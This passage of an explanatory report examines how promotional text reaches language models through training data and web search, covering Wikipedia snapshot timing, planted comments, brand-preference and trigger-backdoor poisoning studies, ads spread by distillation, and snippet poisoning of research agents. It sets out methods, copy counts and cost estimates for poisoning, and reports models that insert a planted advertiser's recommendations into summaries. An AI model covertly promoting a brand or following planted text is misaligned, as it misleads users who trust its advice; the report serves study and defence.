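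The quality score comes from a small program trained to distinguish ordinary web text from examples the researchers considered good. These were mostly conversations with chatbots, along with explanations from ELI5, a Reddit forum for simple answers. The researchers sorted the pages into 24 topics and drew more heavily on the high-scoring pages in each. In one illustration, they drop the bottom 40% of pages and repeat the top 5% seven times. The score measures how closely a page resembles the examples, not whether it is true or who paid for it. Because most of the examples are chatbot conversations, promotional text from a chatbot may score higher than a real customer's clumsy review, though nobody appears to have tested this.

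Filters of this kind can miss plain nonsense. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) searched part of FineWeb, another open collection built from Common Crawl, for the output of Nepenthes. This program traps AI companies' crawlers in a maze of meaningless generated pages. Of the 36 maze pages that Common Crawl had captured in that period, one was in the finished collection. It contained phrases such as "largely outside of the population of Las Vegas", and FineWeb's language filter had rated it as English with 98.5% confidence. That is a good result for the filters overall, but a promotional article has correct grammar and a clear subject, so it has far fewer flaws for them to detect.

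### Wikipedia's separate route

Ettinger and colleagues added Wikipedia to Dolma 3 as a complete copy, so its articles weren't competing with other web pages for inclusion. The copy covers the English and Simple English editions from March 2023, and they also added Wikibooks, a sister site for textbooks. The only filter they describe for this copy removed pages of 25 words or fewer. The copy doesn't include any disclosure that a paid editor made on a talk page or in an edit summary.

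The copy supplies 6.67 million of the collection's 9.97 billion documents, or 0.067%. Some earlier training mixtures, including the one for GPT-3, compensated for Wikipedia's small size by repeating it several times. Ettinger and colleagues instead cut it from 3.69 billion tokens to 2.51 billion, or 0.04% of the final mixture, because they reasoned that a small source has little effect in pretraining, however good it is. Even so, 64% of the Wikipedia and Wikibooks pages reached the model, compared with 33% of the web pages that had passed every earlier filter.

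Wikipedia counts for more in midtraining, a short stage after pretraining that uses selected material. Machine-made questions and answers based on Wikipedia make up 3% of the midtraining text, about 70 times Wikipedia's share of pretraining. They total 3 billion tokens, more than the original Wikipedia text the model read. If an article opens by calling a software company the market leader, a question about the company may well have that as its answer. Similar material made from Reddit posts accounts for another 5.9%, so other pages the public can write also count for more at this stage.

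Older models depended more heavily on Wikipedia. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, note that it supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, a Google model from 2018, and 1.5% of the Pile, a widely used open dataset. BERT's multilingual version was trained only on Wikipedia, in 104 languages. Datasets for languages other than English still tend to rely on it more, because the rest of the web has less text in those languages.

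Wikipedia can also affect which other pages get into training data. According to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026), quality filters typically reward features such as resemblance to Wikipedia. The filter for Olmo 3 is an exception, because its examples came from elsewhere. A filter that rewards this resemblance favours anyone who can imitate an encyclopedia's tone, which a chatbot does easily.

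### Edits that a snapshot catches

Wikimedia publishes complete copies of Wikipedia, called snapshots, twice a month, and developers use these instead of copying the live site. A snapshot can preserve an edit that a volunteer undoes minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated how often someone could cause this on purpose as a form of data poisoning, which means placing text in a model's training data to change its output.

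In 2022, Wikimedia's software copied articles into its snapshot in a regular order, and the researchers could usually estimate to within half an hour when it would reach a given article. They also used 18 months of Wikipedia's public records to measure how fast volunteers undo bad edits, without making any edits themselves. About 32% of the reversals took more than an hour. From the copying times and reversal speeds, they estimated that well-timed edits would have ended up in the snapshot for 6.5% of English articles. For 35 other languages, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller editions were often more exposed because copying them takes less time and the timing varies less.

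The 6.5% estimate is conservative in some ways, since it is based on one attempt per article and on unfavourable timing whenever the records are unclear. But it leaves out the blocks and rate limits that would stop anyone from editing hundreds of thousands of articles in a day, and Carlini and colleagues thought poisoning on that scale was unlikely. They knew of no real case of anyone poisoning a web-scale dataset.

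The researchers proposed two fixes. Wikimedia could copy the articles in random order over a full day, so that nobody could predict when a given article would be copied. Volunteers took 2.5 hours on average to deal with vandalism, so about 90% of badly timed edits would be gone before the copy. Wikimedia could also hold each snapshot back and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Based on the speed of past reversals, a one-day wait would catch 90% of the bad edits that volunteers eventually undo, compared with 50% for a five-minute wait. The researchers calculated these figures from old records and didn't run either procedure. They reported the problem to Wikimedia, whose researchers acknowledged it before the paper came out.

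### Edits that nobody reverts

Timing matters only for an edit that someone will soon undo. With two snapshots a month, an edit made at a random moment has a 0.3% chance of being captured if it lasts an hour and about a 7% chance if it lasts a day. An edit that lasts three weeks will be in at least one snapshot, and most successful paid edits last far longer.

Neither of the fixes that Carlini and colleagues proposed would help here, because both rely on a volunteer noticing the edit within hours. They acknowledge this limit for subtle changes that look valid to a human reviewer. Covert promoters try to write such changes, and would do so even if no model were trained on Wikipedia.

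Any change by Web3 Consulting, Portland's alleged subcontractor, that was online when Wikimedia made the March 2023 snapshot would be in Dolma 3, although editors have since reversed the network's edits. An edit from 2024 could reach Olmo 3 only through the web crawl. When a paid editor removes criticism, as in the article on AGRA, the snapshot lacks it. The model may still learn about the criticism from news reports, so a deletion probably affects the model less than an added claim when the press has covered the subject widely, and more when Wikipedia was one of the few places that mentioned the criticism.

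### Comments on other people's pages

Besides editing Wikipedia, outsiders can comment on many news sites and blogs, and a crawler copies the comments along with the article. Graf and colleagues estimated the inclusion probability for such comments (the chance that planted text ends up in the finished collection). Carlini and colleagues had followed planted text only as far as the snapshot, before filtering.

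Graf and colleagues began with 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl release of December 2025 and found comments on 3.4% of them. They posted nothing on real sites. In their own copies of the pages, they replaced the existing comments with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, then ran the result through the public programs behind Dolma 3. The planted comments survived the conversion to plain text on 71.9% of the pages. Of those pages, 28.8% passed the rules on length, symbols and repetition, 40.4% of the remainder passed the language checks, and 47.1% of what was left passed the quality filter. Together the three filters let through 5.5%. The inclusion probability is therefore:

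0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013, or about 0.13%

The paper's introduction gives 0.15% instead and doesn't explain the difference.

Most of the losses had little to do with the planted text. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, and Graf and colleagues found no significant difference between these and pages with planted comments. When they had GPT-4.1 revise its comments over several rounds in response to the filter results, the pass rate didn't improve significantly either. The filters judge the page as a whole, so a comment is kept or removed along with the article above it, and one comment that passed claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia.

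Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of the crawl is more than Wikipedia's 0.067% share of Dolma 3. But to reach 0.13%, someone would have to comment on every page that has comments, and each comment would be a few dozen words at the foot of a longer text. The estimate also ignores spam blocking and moderation. In a separate sample, only 23% of pages with comments (84,429 of 372,883) accepted them from people without an account. If the main sample has the same share, anonymous comments could reach about 0.03% of the crawl, less than half of Wikipedia's share.

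But the 3.4% no longer matters for someone who already has a comment on a page. The chance that the comment reaches the collection is 71.9% of 5.5%, or about 4%, before the further sampling that decides what the model is trained on. The chance might be higher or lower for customer reviews. They are often the main text of their page, which could help them survive the conversion, but Graf and colleagues didn't test them separately.

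### Rewording and advertisements

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. A planted claim can survive this rewriting. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase pages in the style of Wikipedia. Of 300 pages containing a claim that one company or product was better than another, 65.3% still made the claim afterwards. Only about 1% of the pages with planted gibberish kept it.

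Rewording therefore removes the crudest kinds of planted text but leaves about two-thirds of the kind a promoter would write. It may also make the remaining promotion harder to spot. In roughly half of the pages where the claim survived, the question-and-answer form was gone, so what had looked like a visitor's opinion now read as a plain statement in an encyclopedia's tone.

Ordinary web advertisements were much less likely to be captured. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages and found no text advertisements. Advertising networks fill most slots only when a reader opens the page, and Common Crawl stores the page before they do. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most of the advertisements appeared, but usually in a frame separate from the page's text. None of the text the researchers could extract came from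 an advertiser.

They left out sponsored articles, which publishers put on their own sites and which a crawler would copy like any other article. So the advertising that readers recognise most easily tends to drop out of training data, while promotion that looks like an article or a visitor's comment can stay in.

### What leading developers disclose

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and enforcement began in August 2026. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a total of more than 10 trillion tokens of text. The sources include Common Crawl, pages from OpenAI's own crawler, material from partners, users' conversations and text written by earlier GPT models. OpenAI filtered its public datasets for quality and removed duplicates, but the summary doesn't explain how. OpenAI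 crawled pages until about May 2026, and the model went on sale in Europe that September, so a biased page could reach a leading model within months. Olmo 3, by contrast, was released more than two and a half years after its Wikipedia snapshot.

The summary mentions "reference materials" but doesn't name Wikipedia. OpenAI may still have used it, because the EU's form asks developers to name only public datasets that exceed 3% of the public data of their type, according to datos.gob.es (2025), the Spanish government's open data site. At Dolma 3's proportions, Wikipedia would fall far below that threshold.

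Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* and Anthropic's *Model training notice* list similar broad categories, such as crawled pages and publicly downloadable datasets. The EU form also asks for the top 10% of crawled domains by amount of data, as PYMNTS reports, but OpenAI answered with descriptions such as "region-specific portals". The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Ireland, had found 39 public summaries by early August. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that none identified the specific websites crawled and that most developers who cited Common Crawl didn't say which version they had used. Without knowing the version, outsiders can't check whether it included a particular page.

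The lab's later tally, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, covers 80 summaries and gives GPT-6 Astra's a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. The top grades went to small developers of open models, such as the French company Pleias. The law's purpose may partly explain these grades. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summaries should help copyright holders learn what kinds of content developers used. Someone trying to trace a promotional sentence would need to know the date of the Wikipedia copy, the number of repetitions and how the filters worked.

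### Remedies in data preparation

Graf and colleagues suggest three ways developers could catch more planted text than they do now. They did not test any of the three, and no one else appears to have published a test.

One option is to separate comments from the main text when converting a page, then drop them or filter them more strictly. This would deal with comments on blogs and news sites with little downside. It would be much harder to apply to review sites and forums, where the public's contributions are the content developers want. Ettinger and colleagues even gave extra weight to text made from Reddit posts.

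Developers could also weight text by its source, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. *Anti-AI in the Wild* recommends checking where text comes from, or whether it is correct, instead of how polished it looks. But Wikipedia lets almost anyone edit, so a strict rule against open pages would penalise one of the most useful sources. A more precise rule could use Wikipedia's records, for example to give less weight to articles that only one or two narrowly focused accounts have written. This would raise false alarms, as volunteers' checks already do, but a lower weight in training data would harm a newcomer less than a block from editing would.

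The last suggestion is to compare copies of a page over time and treat newly added public contributions as riskier. This suits blog posts, which rarely change once published, so a new comment on a five-year-old post stands out. Wikipedia articles and review pages change constantly for good reasons, so flagging every new sentence there would help little. A developer could instead admit only sentences that had stayed in Wikipedia for several months, extending the waiting period that Carlini and colleagues proposed. The text would be slightly older, but this would remove nearly all vandalism and many clumsy advertisements. A skilled paid edit would still pass, because it is written to stay up for years.

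## Does biased training text change what a model recommends?

A promotional sentence that reaches the training collection is one among billions, some of them about the same company, and post-training can override what the model learned from it. To find out how much of the effect survives, researchers have planted text in the training data of small models they built themselves. In the experiments closest to advertising, they planted text praising one of two rival brands, and this shifted the models' preferences. But they used far more copies than any paid editor is known to have placed, and in one study post-training removed most of the shift.

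### Praise for one of two rivals

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues trained models of five sizes from scratch, the largest with 7 billion parameters. The training data for each model was 100 billion tokens from an earlier version of Dolma 3, and planted text made up 0.1% of the total.

For one experiment, the researchers drew up 50 pairs of competitors, such as Netflix and Amazon Prime Video or Fitbit and Garmin, and randomly chose one of each pair to favour. GPT-4o wrote 50 questions about each pair, with answers. The researchers put 40 questions per pair into the training data as conversations in which an assistant always preferred the chosen brand, and kept the other ten for testing. They used another 50 pairs to plant false facts, for example that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest.

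The models then went through ordinary post-training in two stages. They learned first from example answers, then from pairs of answers to the same question, with one marked as better. For this second stage, called preference training here, the researchers used direct preference optimization (DPO). To test the result, they compared the probability a model gave to a sentence such as "HP makes more reliable printers than Epson" with the probability it gave to the same sentence with the names swapped. Even after both stages, the models trained on the planted conversations favoured the chosen brands more often than clean models did. Zhang and colleagues plotted the size of the effect but did not give exact figures.

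The planted preference affected anyone who asked about the brands, whereas three other experiments in the study used a trigger, a secret phrase in the user's message that sets off the planted behaviour. In one of them, the trigger was supposed to make the model comply with harmful requests, but post-training removed that behaviour. Post-training includes many examples of refusing harmful requests but hardly any about printers, which may be why the brand preferences lasted.

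The amount of planted text was very large by the standards of covert editing. If the researchers divided it evenly among the 4,000 planted conversations, each took up 25,000 tokens, enough for about 500 copies of a 50-token exchange. Zhang and colleagues thought that an outsider could plausibly control 0.1% of the training text. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of their collection, and Carlini and colleagues had estimated that well-timed edits could reach 6.5% of its articles, which together gives almost 0.3%. That reasoning does not fit newer training data. Wikipedia makes up only 0.04% of Olmo 3's final mixture, so someone who wrote every article in it would still control less than half of 0.1%.

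### How many copies it took

Graf and colleagues, who estimated how often planted comments reach training data, also measured how such text affects a model. They reused three of the brand pairs: Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair they wrote 60 short questions with answers that favoured the first brand on grounds such as safety, comfort or cost. In one answer, Citroen cars handle rough roads better than Renaults and rural drivers prefer them. They put 40 of the 60 into the training text and kept 20 for testing.

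The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with planted text making up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training data. They scored each model by how often it rated the answer favouring the planted brand as more probable than the same answer with the names swapped. A model with no preference would score about 50%, and the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained without planted text (the clean model) scored 52.5%. Planted text raised that score by 11 to 19 points, depending on the rate. After post-training on example conversations with no planted text, the score was only 2 to 3 points above a clean model's.

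A poison rate of 0.001% sounds tiny, but it conceals a lot of repetition. The models read about 40 tokens for each of their parameters, so the largest read 52 billion tokens, of which 520,000 were planted. The 40 planted texts come to about 2,000 tokens if each has 50. The number of times the model read each text is therefore:

(poison rate × 40 × parameters) / 2,000

For the largest model, the formula gives 260 copies of each text at the lowest rate, or 10,400 planted passages in all, and 26,000 copies of each at the highest rate. The table lists the results for some of the other runs.

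| Parameters | Poison rate | Copies of each text | Shift before post-training | Shift after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 13 | 3.0 points | 1.8 points |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 130 | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 142 | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 260 | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 2,600 | 18.7 | 3.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 26,000 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

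Before post-training, the number of copies of a biased text seems to matter more than their share of the training data. A 65-million-parameter model trained on each text 130 times and a 709-million-parameter model trained on it 142 times shifted by similar amounts, although the larger model was trained on eleven times as much other material. After post-training, the smaller model kept more than half of its shift, while the larger one kept about an eighth.

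The remaining effect of 2 to 3 points may be partly due to chance. Each figure averages results from 20 test questions for each of three brand pairs, and at the largest size, planting ten times as much text produced a slightly smaller effect (2.6 points instead of 3.3).

The planted texts behind these figures also looked like conversations, with labels for the user and the assistant. Graf and colleagues tried a version without labels, which is closer to what someone might post under a blog article. At the highest poison rate, it moved the largest model by 18.2 points before post-training. After post-training, the model scored 0.3 points lower than a clean one. This version still put a question before each answer, unlike an encyclopedia article, and neither study tested encyclopedia prose.

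One encyclopedia edit appears in the training data once, if at all. Even if a developer repeats Wikipedia several times and adds machine-generated questions based on it, the model might be trained on the edit about ten times, roughly a thousandth of the 10,400 passages that produced the smallest effect measured in the largest model. The Orangemoody network's 210 articles would have supplied 2% of the 10,400, and they promoted many different clients.

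The researchers also added the planted text to the training data after the step that removes duplicates. A real promoter would need thousands of different wordings to get past that step, and neither study measured whether varied texts work as well as repeated ones.

### Why 250 documents can be enough for a trigger

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) needed far fewer documents in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in each one's training text. Each planted document contained a snippet of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to make the model write gibberish whenever the phrase appeared and write normally otherwise.

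The attack worked at every model size with 250 planted documents, but not with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and only 0.00016% for the largest, but were still effective. Souly and colleagues also trained an existing model to switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of planted examples again mattered far more than their share, although further training on clean text slowly weakened the behavior.

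Doing the same for a brand may take more than 250 pages, because the model also reads about the brand elsewhere. If 250 were enough, covert promotion through training data would be cheap. A trigger phrase appears only in the planted documents, so nothing else in the collection contradicts the association. Citroen and Renault also appear in road tests, sales reports, forum arguments and owners' complaints, all of which teach the model something about how the two compare, and a larger collection has more of them.

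Creating a brand preference also requires a different kind of change. It has to alter how the model weighs things it already associates with both names, whereas producing gibberish after a rare phrase is a separate habit that leaves the rest of the model alone. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, close to the 520,000 that Graf and colleagues planted in their largest model at the lowest rate. The 250 documents produced near-total gibberish, while the text planted by Graf and colleagues produced an 11-point shift, of which 2 points remained after post-training.

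Souly and colleagues did not test whether their triggers survive realistic post-training, and they leave open whether more complex behaviours need more documents. Later work suggests that some complex behaviours do. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted 2,500 documents to teach a model a more complex response to a trigger. The finished model gave that response on only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each.

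In their other runs, which used more planted text, the planted behaviour survived post-training better in larger models, up to 4 billion parameters, whereas in the brand experiments by Graf and colleagues, the preferences survived worse in larger models. The leading commercial models are far larger than any of these, so neither trend can be safely extended to them.

### 125 edits about animal welfare

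All the planted text described so far was written for experiments. *Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) studied edits that real people had made to Wikipedia. Volunteers called the Pro-Animal Wikipedians had made 125 edits, adding sourced passages about animal welfare to 115 articles on subjects such as restaurant chains, supermarkets and politicians. One of the three researchers belongs to the group, and all are affiliated with animal welfare organisations that would welcome a cheap way to influence chatbots. The edits are unpaid and openly sourced, so they are not covert commercial advocacy. But they resemble paid editing at its best in that each sentence can be accurate while the choice of what to add serves a cause.

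The researchers first used TrackStar, a method that ranks passages by whether learning from them would move a model's parameters in a direction that helps it answer a given question. They matched 36 of the added sections, each with another section from the same article, such as the company's history. For 80 questions about animal welfare, the volunteers' sections made up an average of 68% of the five highest-ranked passages, compared with 50% expected by chance. For 90 other questions about the same companies and people, such as how many stores a supermarket has, their share was 52%.

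When a question concerns hens, a passage about caged hens is likely to outrank one about store locations, whoever wrote it. Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge that they have not separated the effect of the group's edits from that of animal welfare text in general. The ranking also covered only 72 passages, so it does not show how much those passages matter compared with the rest of Llama 3.1 8B's training data.

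Next, they fine-tuned (further trained) a smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, on 236 documents, half of them the volunteers' edits and half random passages from Wikipedia. They then used a method called MAGIC, which works backwards through the training, to estimate how leaving out any one document would have changed the model's predictions. They did this five times, shuffling the documents differently each time. In every run, all ten of the most influential documents for animal welfare questions were volunteers' edits. For the other questions, four to six of the top ten were volunteers' edits.

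The edits that most consistently ranked highest contained concrete, dated details, such as a supermarket's commitment to stop selling eggs from caged hens by 2027. Brief statements of a politician's position did not consistently rank near the top.

In the last test, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of the small model on the edits and another on the random passages, then measured each copy's perplexity. Perplexity measures prediction error, and a value of ten means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. On the animal welfare text, the unmodified model scored 11.9, the copy trained on the edits 8.4 and the copy trained on random passages 12.4. The paper's headline improvement of 32% compares the two trained copies. The improvement over the unmodified model is 29%.

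The abstract says the test passages were held out, meaning the model had not trained on them. But the methods section mentions no passages set aside, and describes testing each copy on both sets of training text. If each copy was tested on text it had trained on, the result mainly shows that a model gets better at predicting its own training text.

### The claim about leading models

Brazilek and colleagues conclude from these results that the 125 edits have already shaped how the leading commercial models handle animal welfare. Their experiments don't test this, since they examined two small models and measured the models' predictions rather than their answers. They acknowledge the second limitation and call addressing it important future work.

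Their case for larger models rests on an estimate of how much each edit would be diluted. They compare a small model trained on about a trillion tokens with a leading one trained on 15 trillion, which would dilute each edit 15 times. They then assume that developers give Wikipedia three times its normal weight and train on the data three times, which reduces the dilution to 15 / (3 × 3), or about 1.7. Allowing for uncertainty, they estimate that each edit would be diluted two to five times.

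The effects measured with MAGIC and perplexity came from fine-tuning on 236 documents, half of which were the edits, so this calculation is wrong to start from the small model's pretraining on a trillion tokens. If the 118 edits average 300 tokens, they total 35,400 tokens. Even if a model trained on each edit nine times, the edits would make up about three parts in 100 million of a ten-trillion-token collection. Their share would be about 16 million times smaller than in fine-tuning, not two to five times smaller. Share is a crude guide, since the number of copies can matter more. But nine repetitions are also far fewer than the 260 repetitions of each of 40 texts that left a two-point shift after post-training.

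The assumption about Wikipedia's weight is doubtful too. Brazilek and colleagues write that every known pretraining mixture gives Wikipedia extra weight, but before their paper appeared, the makers of Olmo 3 had cut it by about a third. Brazilek and colleagues also point out that news reports and campaigners' press releases repeat the facts in the edits, which would reinforce them in the model. That's probably true, but it weakens the claim that the edits made the difference, because a model could learn about a broken promise from the trade press without Wikipedia.

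Because the group's edits are dated, researchers could run a better test. They could take open models trained on copies of Wikipedia from before and after the edits, ask them about the edited companies, and compare the change in their answers with the change for similar companies whose articles the group left alone. This would take suitable pairs of models and a few thousand questions, but no new training.

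Readers of an online summary of the study argued more about Wikipedia's rules than about the statistics. One objected that Wikipedia is meant to describe subjects neutrally and is not a propaganda tool. A defender replied that the volunteers cite reliable sources and follow the site's policies. Another reader warned that recruiting outsiders to influence Wikipedia's decisions would break its rule against "meatpuppetry", in which real people act as one another's sockpuppets. Someone else thought the rule covers packing a dispute with allies, not inviting people to join a constructive project.

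One supporter pointed to an article on a British farm assurance scheme. The article includes cases of abuse on farms the scheme had approved, and the supporter thought these cases made it more balanced, which may well be true. But any company that adds awards to its own article could also claim to be supplying missing balance.

### What models recommend without any planted text

The brand experiments measured the effect of planted text on models, but post-training also changes which brands they choose, and no advertiser is known to be involved. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, questioned 102 models about 42 categories, from soda to cloud providers. When asked to name a brand of running shoe, the models usually answered Nike, but when asked to recommend one and then say which they would pick, they usually chose Brooks. The most common choice differed from the most commonly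 named brand in 26 of the categories. For example, the models most often named Chrome, Delta and Walmart but chose Firefox, Singapore Airlines and Aldi.

To find out when this happens, Parikh examined three families of open models whose makers had released a copy after each stage of training. The preference was already present after pretraining. One model completed "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox in 13 of 20 attempts, and "A well-known web browser is" with Chrome in ten. Training on example answers mostly left the choice unchanged. Preference training then raised the chance of choosing the recommended brand over the best-known one by 24, 11 and 16 points in the three families.

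The preference training data contained almost nothing about brands. Parikh searched the 260,000 pairs of answers used for one family of models for requests for advice in the 26 categories. In those pairs, the better answer named the eventually preferred brand three times, and the worse answer named it once. Preferences also shifted for things other than brands. When asked to choose a sauce, one model gave pesto a 5% chance after pretraining and 67% after preference training, mostly because ketchup became less likely.

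Parikh suspects that the models pick up a general taste from other AI models, which decide or help decide which answers are better. There is some evidence for this in the family whose pairs GPT-4o had rated, where preference training moved choices 8 points towards the brands that GPT-4o recommends (90% interval 2 to 14). All three families come from the same laboratory and share much of their recipe, and a different way of measuring places the change one stage later in one of them. The switch itself appears in models from every major developer.

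These shifts are several times larger than the 2 to 3 points that survived in the planted-text experiment. The two studies score choices differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a developer's ordinary post-training decisions affect a brand more than a large planting campaign would. Those decisions can also cancel the campaign's effect or happen to strengthen it, and the promoter can't know which in advance.

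Models still favor familiar brands. In a test reported in *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), models chose among ten products that were identical except for their brand names, of which one was real and nine were invented. The models chose the real brand in all 670 valid trials, compared with about 67 expected by chance. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) reports a similar advantage when models work from web pages. The same page ranked lower under an invented brand name than under its real one.

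The models in Parikh's study preferred brands such as Brooks and Firefox, which are smaller than the market leaders but have been written about for decades. A brand probably has to be familiar before a model will recommend it, but more fame beyond that point does little to help. Planted text would then benefit unknown companies more than famous ones.

### Advertising passed from one model to another

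Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote, so a bias in one model could reach the next without anyone planting it again. Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, using advertisements for an invented company, Gibble. They added 25 examples to the 10,000 used to post-train a "teacher" model. Each example showed the model summarising a product review and inserting a recommendation for Gibble. A smaller "student" model then learned from the teacher's answers, a process called distillation.

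The teacher model advertised Gibble in 69.4% of its review summaries and the student model in 76.9%. One summary of a complaint about broken glass suggested looking for a safer product at Gibble Shopping. Neither model mentioned the company on other tasks, and their scores on standard tests barely changed, so a developer checking only general ability would not have noticed the advertising.

A broader version spread 50 examples over many tasks. On tasks that neither model had trained on, the teacher advertised Gibble 5.6% of the time and the student 33.4%. The student may have advertised more because far more of its training data contained advertisements. The teacher learned from 50 advertising examples among 10,000, but it advertised in about 69% of its answers, so roughly 3,500 of the 5,000 answers that the student learned from contained an advertisement.

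That is also why we can learn little from the result about a covert encyclopedia edit. Chaudhari and colleagues placed their examples directly in the post-training data, which is much smaller and more influential than the pretraining text. They imagine a corrupt contractor who writes example answers for a developer and so would not need Wikipedia. If the teacher had only a slight preference, such as the few points that remained in the brand experiment, most of its answers would look normal, and the researchers did not test whether a student would amplify that preference.

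The experiment does show how a bias could outlast the model that first picked it up. OpenAI lists text by earlier GPT models among the training sources for GPT-6 Astra, and the makers of Olmo 3 trained it partly on answers from other models. If one of those source models had a strong commercial bias, cleaning up the original web page would not remove the bias from models trained on that model's answers.

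### What a covert promoter could expect

For a well-known brand, the evidence suggests that planting text yields little for the money. By Graf and colleagues' figures, about 4% of comments already on a page reach an open training collection, so a promoter would need some 260,000 comments to match the 10,400 passages planted in the largest model's training data at the lowest rate. At the earlier illustrative price of 52 cents for a surviving machine-written review, those comments would cost about $135,000. They would produce a two-point shift if they looked like conversations with an assistant. Passages that looked like ordinary comments left no measurable preference after post-training, even at a hundred times that number. Review sites and blog owners would also notice so many posts about one company.

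An obscure company is a more plausible customer for covert promotion. Hardly any other text mentions its name, so a single Wikipedia article could be most of the text about it in a model's training data. This makes the name a little like a trigger phrase, so the pattern that Souly and colleagues found might apply. But they needed 250 documents, and an obscure company has one article and perhaps a few dozen reviews.

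*Layer of Truth* (2025) also offers some evidence against the idea. When models continued their pretraining on text containing false statements, their beliefs about common, concrete facts shifted more than their beliefs about specialised ones under the same exposure. The models had already learned those facts, though, and a new company has no established reputation to overturn. The brand experiments used famous names, so the effect of a few pages about an unknown brand remains untested.

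Every experiment here added text, so none measured the effect of deletions like those in AGRA's article. Researchers could measure that effect by training two small models on collections that differ only in the deleted paragraphs.

The evidence that a single covert edit to training text can change what a model recommends is therefore weak, and a campaign would need enough text to require bulk posting. The evidence is stronger for changes made during post-training, but those require access to a developer's data. The published work supports the narrower claim that enough repeated text can bias a small model, and that post-training does not always remove the bias.

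A reputation firm could sell the service anyway, because its client would struggle to check the result. The client would have to ask the old and new versions of the chatbot about 6,300 questions each to have a good chance of detecting a 2.5-point shift from an even split. If the answers did change, the client still couldn't tell whether the planted text or the developer's new round of preference training had caused it.

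## How do biased pages reach answers through web search?

A promoter can try to influence a chatbot's recommendations without waiting for a new model. Retrieval, the web search a chatbot does while answering, can give an existing model a planted sentence within days.

The search engine returns a list of pages, each with an extract of about 25 words, called a snippet. The system keeps some of the results and reads either the snippets or the full pages. A planted sentence affects the answer only if the search engine returns the page, the system keeps the part containing the sentence, and the model uses it.

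Unreliable content can reach AI answers through web search even when nobody is promoting anything. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, once advised users to add glue to pizza sauce after picking up an 11-year-old joke on Reddit, as Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) note in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*.

### Pages that keep coming back

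Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech studied deep-research agents, which split a question into many searches and write a long report with citations. Reading many pages might seem to protect these agents, since any one page is a small part of what they collect.

The researchers ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, which all used Google's search results and had GPT-4o-mini write the text. The questions included many rewordings of requests such as where to have brunch in Detroit, how to cancel Xfinity home internet and which cryptocurrency to buy. They chose topics on which people often consult forums and a promoter could make money, so the results don't represent web searches in general.

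Eight publicly writable sites, including Reddit, YouTube and Facebook, supplied 17% to 23% of the pages that the agents retrieved. Reddit supplied most of these pages, 54% to 71% depending on the agent. Wikipedia was one of five sites that together supplied less than 9% of the publicly writable pages, so it made up at most about 1.6% of everything an agent retrieved. The experiment is therefore mainly evidence about forums. Wikipedia doesn't give advice, and it might well come up more often in response to questions about a company's history.

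The agents retrieved some of the same pages for differently worded questions. STORM retrieved 163 publicly writable pages for at least two questions on the same topic, and OmniThink found one YouTube video for all 11 questions that compared a Roomba with a Dyson vacuum cleaner. Someone who altered such a page could reach many users without knowing how they had phrased their questions. For weight-loss supplements, however, each agent found at most one recurring page, perhaps because health authorities' websites fill the results.

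### What 13 words did

A program intercepted the agent's search results and added about 13 words praising an invented product or business to one page's snippet. The researchers posted nothing online. They used the publicly writable page that the agent had retrieved most often for that topic. If a search didn't return that page, the agent received unaltered results.

In one run, the added words recommended Sol Azteca, a made-up Mexican restaurant near Austin, and the snippet came from a Reddit thread about local food. Co-STORM's report described several real restaurants and then called Sol Azteca "highly recommended", with a link to the thread.

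Searches returned the altered page in 60.6% of Co-STORM's runs, and the report named the invented product in 50.6% of those. The overall rate was therefore:

0.606 × 0.506 = 0.307, or 30.7%

Reports named the product only if a search had returned the altered page. The table compares the three agents and includes a second test, in which the agents read full Reddit threads and the researchers altered three pages per topic.

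| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Snippets:** altered page returned | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Product named, when the page was returned | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |
| Product named, all runs | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| **Full threads:** altered page returned | 35.7% | 75.6% | 61.7% |
| Product named, when the page was returned | 52.5% | 40.6% | 29.7% |
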